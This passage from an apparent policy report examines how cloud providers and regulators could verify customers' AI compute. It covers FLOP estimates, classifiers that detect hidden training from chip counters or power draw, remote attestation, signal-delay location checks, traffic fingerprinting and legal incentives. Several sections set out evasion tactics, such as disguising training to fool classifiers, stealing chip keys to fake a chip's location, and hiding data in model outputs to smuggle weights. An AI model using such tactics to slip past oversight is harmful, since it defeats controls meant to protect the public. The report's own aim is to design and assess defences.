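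They judged what providers could do in each role without reading a customer's code or data, drawing partly on interviews with six commercial providers in 2023 and 2024.

| Role | Feasible without reading code or data | Not yet feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Keeping out opportunistic attackers | Keeping out expert, persistent attackers such as state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Keeping billing, power and network records | Seeing the customer's use of other providers |
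| Verifier | Checking identity, spotting large training runs, estimating FLOP | Confirming which data a model learned from or which safety tests it had |
| Enforcer | Closing an account or reducing its capacity | Blocking one particular model while the account stays open |

### Calculating a customer's FLOP

A provider can estimate the size of a customer's job with one multiplication:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

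The lease gives the number of chips and the length of use, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the chips reach. It is always below 100 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose a customer rents 758 H100s, just enough to exceed the American threshold of November 2026. At the chip's 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations per second and 40 percent utilisation, the cluster would perform:

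758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

In 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the customer's cluster would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would need about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists that threshold as still in force in September 2026. The Act allows the threshold to be changed, and some researchers have recommended 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The same cluster would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

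The amount of computation a customer performs depends heavily on the utilisation and the number format, neither of which the lease specifies. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

| Assumption for 758 H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Days to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30 percent utilisation | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 515 |
| 16-bit, 40 percent | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 386 |
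| 16-bit, 50 percent | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 309 |
| 8-bit, 40 percent | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 193 |
| 16-bit, 100 percent | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 154 |

No customer could achieve the performance in the last row in practice, but the row is useful to an overseer because it sets the earliest possible date. A customer who used only 16-bit numbers could not have reached 10²⁵ FLOP on this cluster before day 154, however efficiently the chips ran. If the customer might have used 8-bit numbers, the overseer can rule that total out only until day 77.

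Published estimates can differ for the same reasons. Heim and colleagues wrote that a developer would need around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation to reach 10²⁶ operations. The formula gives about 38,000 H100s at the chip's 16-bit peak speed. Their figure implies a peak of only about 630 trillion operations per second per chip, so an overseer should ask which peak speed a provider has assumed.

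On older chips the number format can matter even more. The peak speed of Nvidia's A100 ranges from 19.5 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, a factor of 32. The American reporting order that President Trump revoked in 2025 counted both integer and floating-point operations, but the EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations, which strictly speaking exclude integer ones.

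A provider can reduce its uncertainty about a customer's work by measuring utilisation. Chips contain performance counters, small circuits that count events such as instructions executed and data moved. The provider has to choose the right counter, because the common "GPU utilisation" reading is only the share of time the chip was doing anything. A chip can show 100 percent while doing a small fraction of the arithmetic it is capable of.

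### Limits on capacity and limits on total use

The American threshold is based on computing capacity and the EU's on total use, so a customer can pass one without passing the other. A customer that kept 750 H100s for two years at 40 percent utilisation would stay below the American threshold but use about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to pass the EU threshold if all of it went into one model. A customer with 20,000 H100s for ten days at the same utilisation would exceed the American threshold 26 times over but use only 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

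The two limits also take effect at different times. A provider knows a customer's capacity when it signs the lease, so it can refuse before any work begins, but it learns the total only as the work proceeds. Heim and colleagues recommend recording both, partly because an unusually high rate may be the only sign that a customer is splitting a long training run into stretches and running each with a different provider.

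The customer's total compute is an upper limit on the compute used to train any single model. A customer that used 10²⁵ FLOP might have trained one large model or fifty small ones, or it might have trained nothing and used the compute to answer questions from the public. To apply a rule about training, the provider has to find out what the chips were used for.

### Checking the total with a power meter

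An overseer that doubts the provider's figures could put its own meter on the power cable, but it would be hard to work out the number of operations from the electricity used. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values that the chip multiplies, and whoever runs the machine can change all of these.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much secret work a customer could do while the power reading stayed consistent with the declared work. Using measurements from A100s, they found that in the worst case the secret work could reach 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the secret work may use a faster format. For example, if declared 16-bit work takes up half the time, 8-bit work running twice as fast can complete as many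 operations in the other half as 16-bit work could in the whole period.

That figure assumes that every unknown takes the value most helpful to the cheater at the same time, which may not be possible. A schedule designed to draw the same energy as honest work still hid at least 41 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure fell to 5.9 percent under the strictest conditions considered, in which the overseer could, for example, rerun the declared job and measure how much power it needed. A power meter alone is therefore a poor way to count FLOP, but it is more useful for telling one kind of work from another.

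### How training differs from inference

Each training step begins with the forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of data. The chips then run the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, to calculate how to change each of the model's internal numbers. They then combine their results and update the model. Inference needs only the forward pass.

Training and inference draw power in different patterns. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then wait together while they exchange results, so the power rises and falls in a regular cycle, about once a second. Inference is less regular because users send requests at different times. The chips also draw more power while processing a user's prompt than while generating the answer, because during generation they spend more of the time fetching data from memory.

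Network traffic also differs between training and answering users' questions. Chips in a training run usually have to keep sharing updates, whereas chips answering unrelated questions have nothing to share. A training run also needs little contact with the internet, while a public chatbot exchanges messages with users all day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that newer methods of training across distant machines may make traffic between chips a less reliable sign. It also describes sudden jumps in power use at the start of training, which reached tens of megawatts when Meta trained Llama 3.1, but notes that a developer could probably smooth them out cheaply by adding servers gradually.

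Heim and colleagues suggest how a provider could turn these signs into a routine check:

1. The provider lists the clusters it offers that are large enough to train a leading model.
2. It runs known jobs on them and records the measurements.
3. It uses the results to set thresholds, or to train a classifier, a program that sorts new jobs into categories.
4. It asks each customer on such a cluster to declare what it will run.
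5. It compares the declaration with the classifier's result and investigates if they disagree or the result is unclear.

### Detection from chip counters

The best evidence for the third step is Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded 1,404 runs, including training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of Nvidia GPU. They read nine counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. The readings contained none of the customer's code or data, and taking them did not measurably slow the work.

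The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time about whether a chip was training. It missed 1.1 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work. Even that error rate could be a problem for a provider, because most customers are honest. Suppose the provider checked 1,000 large jobs once each and 20 were secret training runs. The classifier would probably catch all or nearly all 20, but it would also flag about 30 of the 980 legitimate jobs, so most of the customers under suspicion would be innocent. Repeated checks would reduce random errors, but they would help less if a particular kind of legitimate job always resembled training.

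Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they designed ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. They tried 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chip down or mixing short bursts of training into inference. After retraining, the classifier detected every disguise it had seen before but was less reliable on new ones. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the previous classifier and trained only while that copy rated training unlikely. Some tactics from that round evaded the previous classifier up to 94 percent of the time. The retrained classifier detected 43 to 87 percent of the disguises from that round that it had not seen.

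The classifier's worst results came from single chips. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips. Large training runs may be easier to detect because their chips have to communicate, but these tests used at most eight chips in one server, so they don't show how well the classifier would work on several thousand.

### Detection from electricity alone

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 instead of using the chip's own counters. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. The most distinctive sign of training was a brief, deep dip in power while the chip updated the model.

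The tests also included four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The classifier was tested on each disguise after learning from the other three, and it caught at least 99 percent of the samples for three of the four. The exception interleaved inference with training that changed only a small part of the model, so the dip was very short. The classifier caught 48 to 88 percent of those samples, and an extra rule for detecting the dip raised this to at least 98 percent.

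A probe on every chip would be expensive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examined whether one meter could cover a whole building. They simulated a data centre's power draw and searched it for the regular cycle of training, using a method from sonar and astronomy that can follow a signal as its frequency drifts. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, so an ordinary electricity bill would not have enough detail.

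Drastically varying the amount of work in each training step was the only disguise that worked. It hid up to 73 percent of five-minute samples, but the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training this way took 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same quality.

These figures come from simulated power data, and nobody has yet confirmed them at a real data centre. The method detects a regular cycle, which other machines might also produce, and would not work on training without one. In the basic simulation, the training run used 90 percent of the site's peak computing power, and disguised runs used as little as 20 percent. A customer with 758 chips in a 36,000-chip data centre would use about 2 percent, so the provider would have to meter that customer's racks separately.

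### What remains under a bare-metal lease

Rahman and Tajdari's results apply when customers control their own programs but not the underlying system that reads the counters, which is a reasonable assumption for a virtual machine. On a bare-metal lease, the customer controls all the software on the server, so it could report false readings or replay old ones from a harmless job. Unless the chip signs the readings, the provider has little reason to trust them.

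| Measurement | On a virtual machine | On a bare-metal lease |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | Reliable | Reliable |
| Power at the rack | Reliable | Reliable |
| Traffic between servers and to the internet | Visible | Visible on the provider's own network equipment |
| Traffic between chips inside a server | Usually available | Only through the customer's software |
| Chip counters | Usually available | Only through the customer's software |

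The provider can still calculate the upper limit on FLOP from just the lease and the chip's specifications. It can also install its own power meters. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that their probe requires physical access, which would seriously hinder a regulator abroad but not the company that runs the building.

A provider renting out bare metal therefore has enough information to notice a large, undisguised training run, but could rarely prove what a determined customer was doing. If the measurements conflict with the customer's declaration, the sensible next step is to ask the customer for an explanation, and to involve the overseer if it is poor.

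### When the customer is not training

Compute rules mostly concern training, partly because training used to determine how capable a model was. Developers now also improve results by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times, which uses more compute during inference. In an example from Ansari's September paper, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes up for less training with repeated inference. The second model would fall below the EU threshold. Ansari found that the EU, American and British thresholds all ignored inference.

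A provider can estimate the total FLOP used for inference with the same formula as for training, but the number says less about what the customer is doing. A common approximation is:

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × the model's active parameters × tokens

A provider that doesn't know the size of a customer's model can't tell from the FLOP how many tokens, or pieces of text, the model processed. At 10 percent utilisation, 758 H100s could process about 375,000 tokens a second with a model of 100 billion active parameters (the internal numbers it uses for a given input), or ten times as many with one of 10 billion. The provider also can't tell whether the model is serving a million people asking for recipes or a few automated programs looking for security flaws.

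Request records would help to separate these cases, but a provider has them only if it runs the model itself.

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for overseeing inference on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Fifteen relied on technology already in commercial use, but the rating meant only that the technology existed, and it might not be reliable enough for regulation. The mechanisms worked against users of low or medium skill as long as the company running the model cooperated. None was adequate against a state that ran the model itself and wanted to hide what it was doing. Ansari rated monitoring inference through power and cost as speculative, although the earlier hardware paper had described power monitoring as ready for coarsely detecting large computing sites.

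These ratings are one author's judgements. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Still, the ratings suggest that identity checks and request records are a better basis for overseeing inference than power meters.

The American rule avoids part of the problem because its capacity limit covers both training and inference. But to check the rule's exception for recommender systems, a provider would have to distinguish between kinds of inference, which the classifiers above were not built to do. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that identifies types of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. Its measurements make a job take 13 to 54 times as long, however, so a provider could not run it continuously on a customer's machines.

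The line between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers is inference done for training, and a developer can do it on separate machines. A provider that hosted only those machines could mistake the work for ordinary inference, even if its measurements were perfect.

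### The provider's conflict of interest

Providers have a good reason to measure use accurately, since they want payment for every chip-hour. They have much less reason to tell an overseer what they find, because they could lose the customer they report, and other customers might leave if they learned of it.

Datasection's position in Osaka shows how strong this pressure can be. Its anchor customer accounted for roughly half of its forecast sales for the year, so reporting anything suspicious could have cost it that income. A large cloud company depends less on any one customer and can act more easily, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it suspended some services to an Israeli military unit.

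A fine deters a provider only if its expected cost exceeds the gain from staying silent. Suppose a provider earns $30 million a year in profit from a customer and thinks the overseer has a 10 percent chance each year of discovering a false report. The fine would have to exceed $300 million to deter it. Few regulators impose fines that large on a mid-sized company, especially one abroad. The threat of losing future chip shipments may work better. An overseer can also reduce the fine it needs by raising the chance of discovery.

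The conflict of interest is worst when the provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners. Heim and colleagues cite Google as an example of the first case, and OpenAI's ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon as examples of the second. Both partners gain when the developer progresses quickly, so they have unusually strong reasons to agree on a false report. Within a single company, there may be no invoice to compare with the usage records.

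### Liability and safe harbours

Lawmakers could make providers liable for failing to report, but a provider that is liable only for what it knows has a reason to avoid finding out. American law on child sexual abuse material has this weakness because it requires online services to report such material when they become aware of it but does not require them to search for it. A compute law could avoid the problem by specifying which measurements a provider must take and keep, so that a missing record would itself be a violation.

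Providers can't see most of their customers' work, so if they were strictly liable for whatever customers do, they might refuse unfamiliar customers or report almost everyone. An overseer with thousands of precautionary reports would struggle to find the important ones, particularly with false-alarm rates around 3 percent.

A safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that follow set rules, could reduce both problems. It could protect a provider from punishment for a customer's secret training run if the provider had made the required checks and reported what it found. It could also stop the customer from suing over a report made in good faith. American banks already have this protection when they report suspicious transactions. Protection from punishment should not cover a provider that ignored clear evidence, or the checks would become a formality.

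Safe harbours are harder to arrange across borders. An American law could protect a Japanese provider from American penalties, but a Japanese court would still decide whether the provider had broken its contract or Japan's privacy law by sending the report. The host state would have to grant the protection too, or the contract would have to permit such reports from the start.

### Checking the provider

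The overseer also needs evidence that does not come from the provider. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry of chip sales, unannounced spot checks, licences that a dishonest provider could lose, and protection for whistleblowers. The overseer can make some comparisons without a visit. If a supplier sold the provider 5,000 chips but the provider's usage records cover only 4,000, the provider has to explain the other 1,000. The overseer can also compare the provider's power readings with the electricity company's, and the provider's usage records with customers' invoices.

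A provider that wanted to hide a customer would have to make all these records agree, and would need the customer's help with some of them. This is harder than changing one report, but a provider and customer with a common interest could do it. Heim and colleagues think the regulator may need to directly inspect companies that run their own data centres. A foreign overseer can do this only with the host state's consent.

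## Proofs sent by the hardware

If a provider and its customer both gain from a false report, they can make their records agree. An overseer in another country would then want evidence that neither of them can forge, and the chip is one possible source. AI chips can already send signed statements about their identity and basic software, which an overseer can also use to estimate where the chips are. The chips can't yet send a trustworthy account of what a customer computed, and anyone who has physical access to a chip can try to tamper with it.

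### How remote attestation works

In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity, software or state so that a distant party can check it. The chip signs with a private key that stays inside it. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one.

Suppose an overseer in Washington wants to check a B200 in Osaka:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a private key into the chip. It also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. The key that the manufacturer uses to vouch for all its chips is called the root key.
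2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the basic software that controls it. It also takes a measurement, which is a hash of the firmware and settings. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the original.
3. The overseer sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the challenge together. The operator can't reuse an old reply, because it would contain the wrong number.
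5. The overseer checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurement with the manufacturer's reference value for that firmware.

Nvidia offers a version of this to its customers. Software on the server collects the signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference files that Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware. The check runs daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail.

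A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware or settings. It doesn't show which program the customer ran or how many FLOP the program used. The chip could in principle sign its performance counters too, which would help with bare-metal leases, where the customer can falsify the readings. But Ansari warns that today's counters were designed for debugging and can be manipulated through the firmware.

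Attestation also can't reveal a chip that never responds. The overseer would notice the missing response only if its sales records listed the chip, so it would miss a smuggled one.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses attestation to protect the customer from the provider. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine, including the provider's software. Before sending any data, the customer uses attestation to check that the environment is genuine.

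An overseer could use the same technology to learn one fact about a model without seeing the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests this for safety tests between rival states. The developer and the overseer would both approve the test program, and the protected environment would run only that program. The developer would supply its encrypted model, and the overseer would receive a signed result. The paper adds that the overseer would need proof that the developer was using the same model elsewhere, because the developer could otherwise submit a harmless one for testing.

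Ansari describes other facts a developer might prove this way, such as not having trained on a banned dataset or having kept a training run below a FLOP threshold. He says this use still needs research and development, partly because the protection did not cover jobs running on several GPUs. His sources for that limit predate Nvidia's announcements of protection for groups of GPUs and, in its Vera Rubin generation, for a whole rack. A proof for a large training run would still have to cover hundreds of racks and the connections between them.

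Confidential computing makes oversight harder unless there is an agreement on what to prove. A provider that rents out virtual machines can usually read the chip counters, but the H100's standard confidential mode turns off its performance counters because they could leak the customer's data. The provider then knows little more than it would on a bare-metal lease. A law or contract could allow confidential computing on large clusters only if the customer sends the overseer signed proof of certain facts.

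### Locating a chip by signal delay

An overseer can use the speed of light to limit where a chip could be. It sets up a server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A reply that arrives after 5 milliseconds must have come from within 500 km. If the server is in Osaka, the chip can't be in Shanghai, about 1,360 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 13.6 milliseconds. The chip could be in Tokyo, about 400 km away, but an overseer worried about smuggling to China may not mind.

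The same result is much less useful near a border. Nanning, in southern China, is about 320 km from Hanoi, so a chip in Nanning could respond to a server in Hanoi within 5 milliseconds. The overseer could not tell from that response whether the chip was in Vietnam or China.

Real replies take longer than the formula assumes, because cables rarely run straight and the network equipment and the chip take time to process the message. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance. An operator can also delay a reply on purpose, but it can't make the signal travel faster than light. So a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean a poor connection. The overseer can narrow down the chip's location by timing replies to several servers and finding where their circles overlap.

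According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That would not reliably distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as feasible in the near term.

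The main way to cheat is to steal the chip's private key. A smuggler could then leave a small computer in Osaka to sign the replies while the chip ran in Shanghai. Forwarding the challenges to Shanghai would not work, because the extra distance would add a detectable delay.

Even a perfect location check would not show who was using a chip remotely. In the Osaka lease, it would have confirmed that all 5,000 chips were in Japan, which nobody disputed, but not whether Tencent was using them. It could have been more useful in the Megaspeed case, where investigators wanted to know whether servers had left Malaysia, but it would not have identified the people behind Apex's rentals.

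### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest current use of these methods is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres. Nvidia designed it mainly to help operators find faults and idle machines. Operators install a small program on each server. The program collects data on the GPUs, the server and the network, including power, temperature, utilisation, memory traffic and errors. It can read these data but can't change the server's settings. Nvidia has published the program's source code, so customers can check what it collects.

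The program sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can download reports. Nvidia also gathers anonymous fault data from all its users. The published descriptions do not mention a live feed to the US government.

The service can also estimate a chip's location. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, relaying a Reuters report, says the service uses the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, and the result is about as accurate as locating a device by its internet address. That is usually enough to identify the country, but it can be wrong.

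Nvidia first described the software, in 2025, as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive was due to testify to Congress, the company said it would require non-US neoclouds to use it. The stated purpose, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". The announcement mentions only non-US neoclouds, so a foreign data centre owned by AWS apparently falls outside the requirement.

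Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is fewer than three clusters of the size Aolani planned in Malaysia. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for an operator that ignores it. Nvidia's most obvious sanction would be to refuse the operator's next shipment. Nvidia also hasn't explained how the location check will work in an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

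The service has two technical gaps as a tool for oversight. First, it supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so an H100 or H200 can send its operating data but not the signed integrity check. Second, Nvidia describes signatures on the integrity measurements but not on the power or utilisation readings. If those readings are unsigned, whoever controls the server could alter them before they reach Nvidia. On a bare-metal lease, the customer controls the server and could also remove the program, although Nvidia would then notice that the server had stopped reporting.

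### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported advanced AI chips so that the department could check whether anyone had diverted them to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, shortly after the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

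The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's own staff had told him otherwise in technical discussions, and recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, citing an interview with *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia did not put this in writing or comment on Foster's account. Its decision less than three weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least basic tracking is feasible.

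The bill might not result in chips sending any proof. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The Commerce Department would choose among them, so it could rely on people counting chips. It would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original version. Companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, or when there was evidence of tampering.

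The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, though it could decide not to. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks might not begin until December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until late 2030. The committee's text would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user.

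By 4 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act, with few changes, to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland. Congress still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. The Chip Security Act concerns where chips are, but the AI Overwatch Act, in the same package, includes provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.

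### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

Location checks and attestation do not show what a known cluster is computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes approaching that problem from outside the chips. A device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world would record a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The device is designed for clusters that answer customers' requests with language models.

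The check would work as follows:

1. Every packet, or small unit of network data, passes through the device.
2. The device overwrites parts of the packet that a cheater could use to hide a message, such as freely chosen connection numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that nobody can send a code through their timing.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the overseer. The operator keeps the full data.
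4. Later, the overseer picks some hashes at random and asks the operator to account for them.
5. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which runs the same computation again and checks that it produces the same hash. The overseer doesn't see the data.

If the operator can account for enough randomly chosen hashes, the overseer gains confidence that the declared work used up the cluster's capacity. The overseer doesn't have to check everything. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, the chance of finding at least one in 3,200 random checks is:

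1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

#### Avoiding a processor that both sides must trust

A rival state would worry that the device might send its secrets to the overseer, while the overseer would worry that the operator had rigged the device. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any software, give each side a copy of the signals, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. The operator can check that only hashes go to the overseer, and the overseer can check that nobody has altered them.

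The replacement connection numbers have to be random because predictable ones would help hackers. But either side could hide a message in numbers it chose alone, so each side commits to its own random number before seeing the other's. They then reveal both numbers and combine them, so neither side controls the result.

Hashes can leak information if the original message is very short. A typical language model has only about 200,000 different tokens. If each hash covered a single token, the overseer could calculate all 200,000 hashes in advance and look up which token produced each hash. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

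#### Cost and tests

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs running at full capacity would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of data a year. At €500 per 28-terabyte hard drive, this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate covers only the drives, but it assumes very inefficient storage, so the real cost could be lower. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

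Nobody has built the device. The team simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data centre. Other engineers have built equipment that performs the separate functions at such link speeds, and stock exchanges already use similar network taps, so speed may not be the hardest problem.

A bigger problem is that a cheating operator could hide data in the model's answers. When a language model runs twice on the same input, tiny rounding differences can change its output, so the checking facility has to accept small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheater could hide about 0.1 bits in each token this way. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could then leak:

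200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is the worst case, but it matters because a secret training run may take months and still produce only one file worth stealing. Engineers could largely close this channel by making models always give exactly the same output for the same input. Some developers have managed this, but only under controlled conditions or with specially written software. An operator could also leak data by pretending that a machine had failed partway through an answer, but only about 1,000 bits a day.

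The device also doesn't limit hidden messages going into the cluster, and it would miss any that left by another route, such as a concealed radio or signals in the power line. The overseer would therefore need someone to seal and watch the building. The device reduces how much the two sides must trust each other's electronics, but a foreign overseer would still need the operator's consent to install it and the host state's consent to guard it.

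### What could be deployed in 2026

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by how soon they could be used. The table separates mechanisms that depend on proof sent by the chip from some of the others.

| Readiness | Proof from the chip | Other mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | None | Provider records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Near term | Commercial remote attestation, location by signal delay | Know-your-customer checks, chip registries |
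| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant FLOP counters, proof of what a protected program did, proof of training | Remote disabling |
| Speculative | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Limits on connections between chips |

Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, a month after Ansari's paper, so basic attestation now arguably belongs in the top row for cooperative operators. It would need more work before an overseer could rely on it against a hostile state.

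A tamper-resistant FLOP counter would be especially useful, because it could replace the provider's estimate of utilisation with a signed total. One design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each counting down an allowance as the chip worked. Each circuit would have about 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips.

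Proof of training would show how a developer produced a model. During training, the chip would periodically save hashes of the model's weights, and the developer would keep full copies of those weights. An inspector could later repeat a short part of the run on a trusted cluster to check whether it led from one saved copy to the next. Researchers have not yet found a way to do this that is both efficient and provably secure.

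For older chips, a separate device may be more practical. Some researchers propose placing a second processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys its keys if someone opens it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

### Physical attacks on the chip

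The possible attacker here owns the building and can open the server, change its voltage, measure its power use or probe its circuits, whereas software security is built for remote attackers. Ansari notes that the H100's security features, which Nvidia designed to protect cloud customers from one another, do not protect the chip from physical attack.

In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated such an attack, which they called TEE.fail, using a device costing less than $1,000. They placed the device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With those keys they could forge proof that a program was running in a protected environment. The attack required physical access to the server, which an operator has but an ordinary hacker would not.

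Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Ordinary companies would mostly look for weaknesses in the software, and manufacturers can deal with many of those. Well-funded groups outside government could measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. States could cut open a chip and edit its circuits. But doing this one chip at a time would be slow, and an operator that wanted to fake the location of 758 H100s would need the keys from all 758. A state would do better to insert a weakness at the factory, which could affect every chip in a production run.

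Ansari therefore argues that the hardware can be breakable, as long as cheating costs a company more than complying and a state's tampering leaves evidence. A seal or enclosure can record that someone has opened a server, but the overseer needs a reliable way to examine it. Remote proof can reduce the number of visits, but it can't replace them all when the overseer is dealing with a determined state.

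### Who holds the root key

Nvidia holds the root key for its own chips, and whoever controls that key could make a fake chip look genuine. Nvidia also runs the service that checks the chips and publishes the reference values. An overseer could send its own challenges and verify the signatures itself instead of relying on Nvidia's pass-or-fail result. It would still have to trust that Nvidia had never certified a false key or approved firmware with a hidden function.

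This is a fairly small problem for the US government, which can give Nvidia orders. A European regulator might accept the risk because it would otherwise have to take the operator's word. China has much less reason to accept it. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but a foreign government can't easily check that. Washington would likewise have little faith in a signature from a Huawei chip.

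A rival state's companies may accept Nvidia's root key anyway, because they want the chips. A government that already has a cluster and wants to keep its work secret has much less reason to accept it. An agreement between rivals would need a system that neither side controlled.

The two sides could use a published design for the security processor and each certify its keys, so that a proof would count only with both signatures. Each side would then have to check that the factory had followed the design. A survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues found that no single method of checking gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved research problem, and suggests putting separate monitoring devices on chips that neither side can trust.

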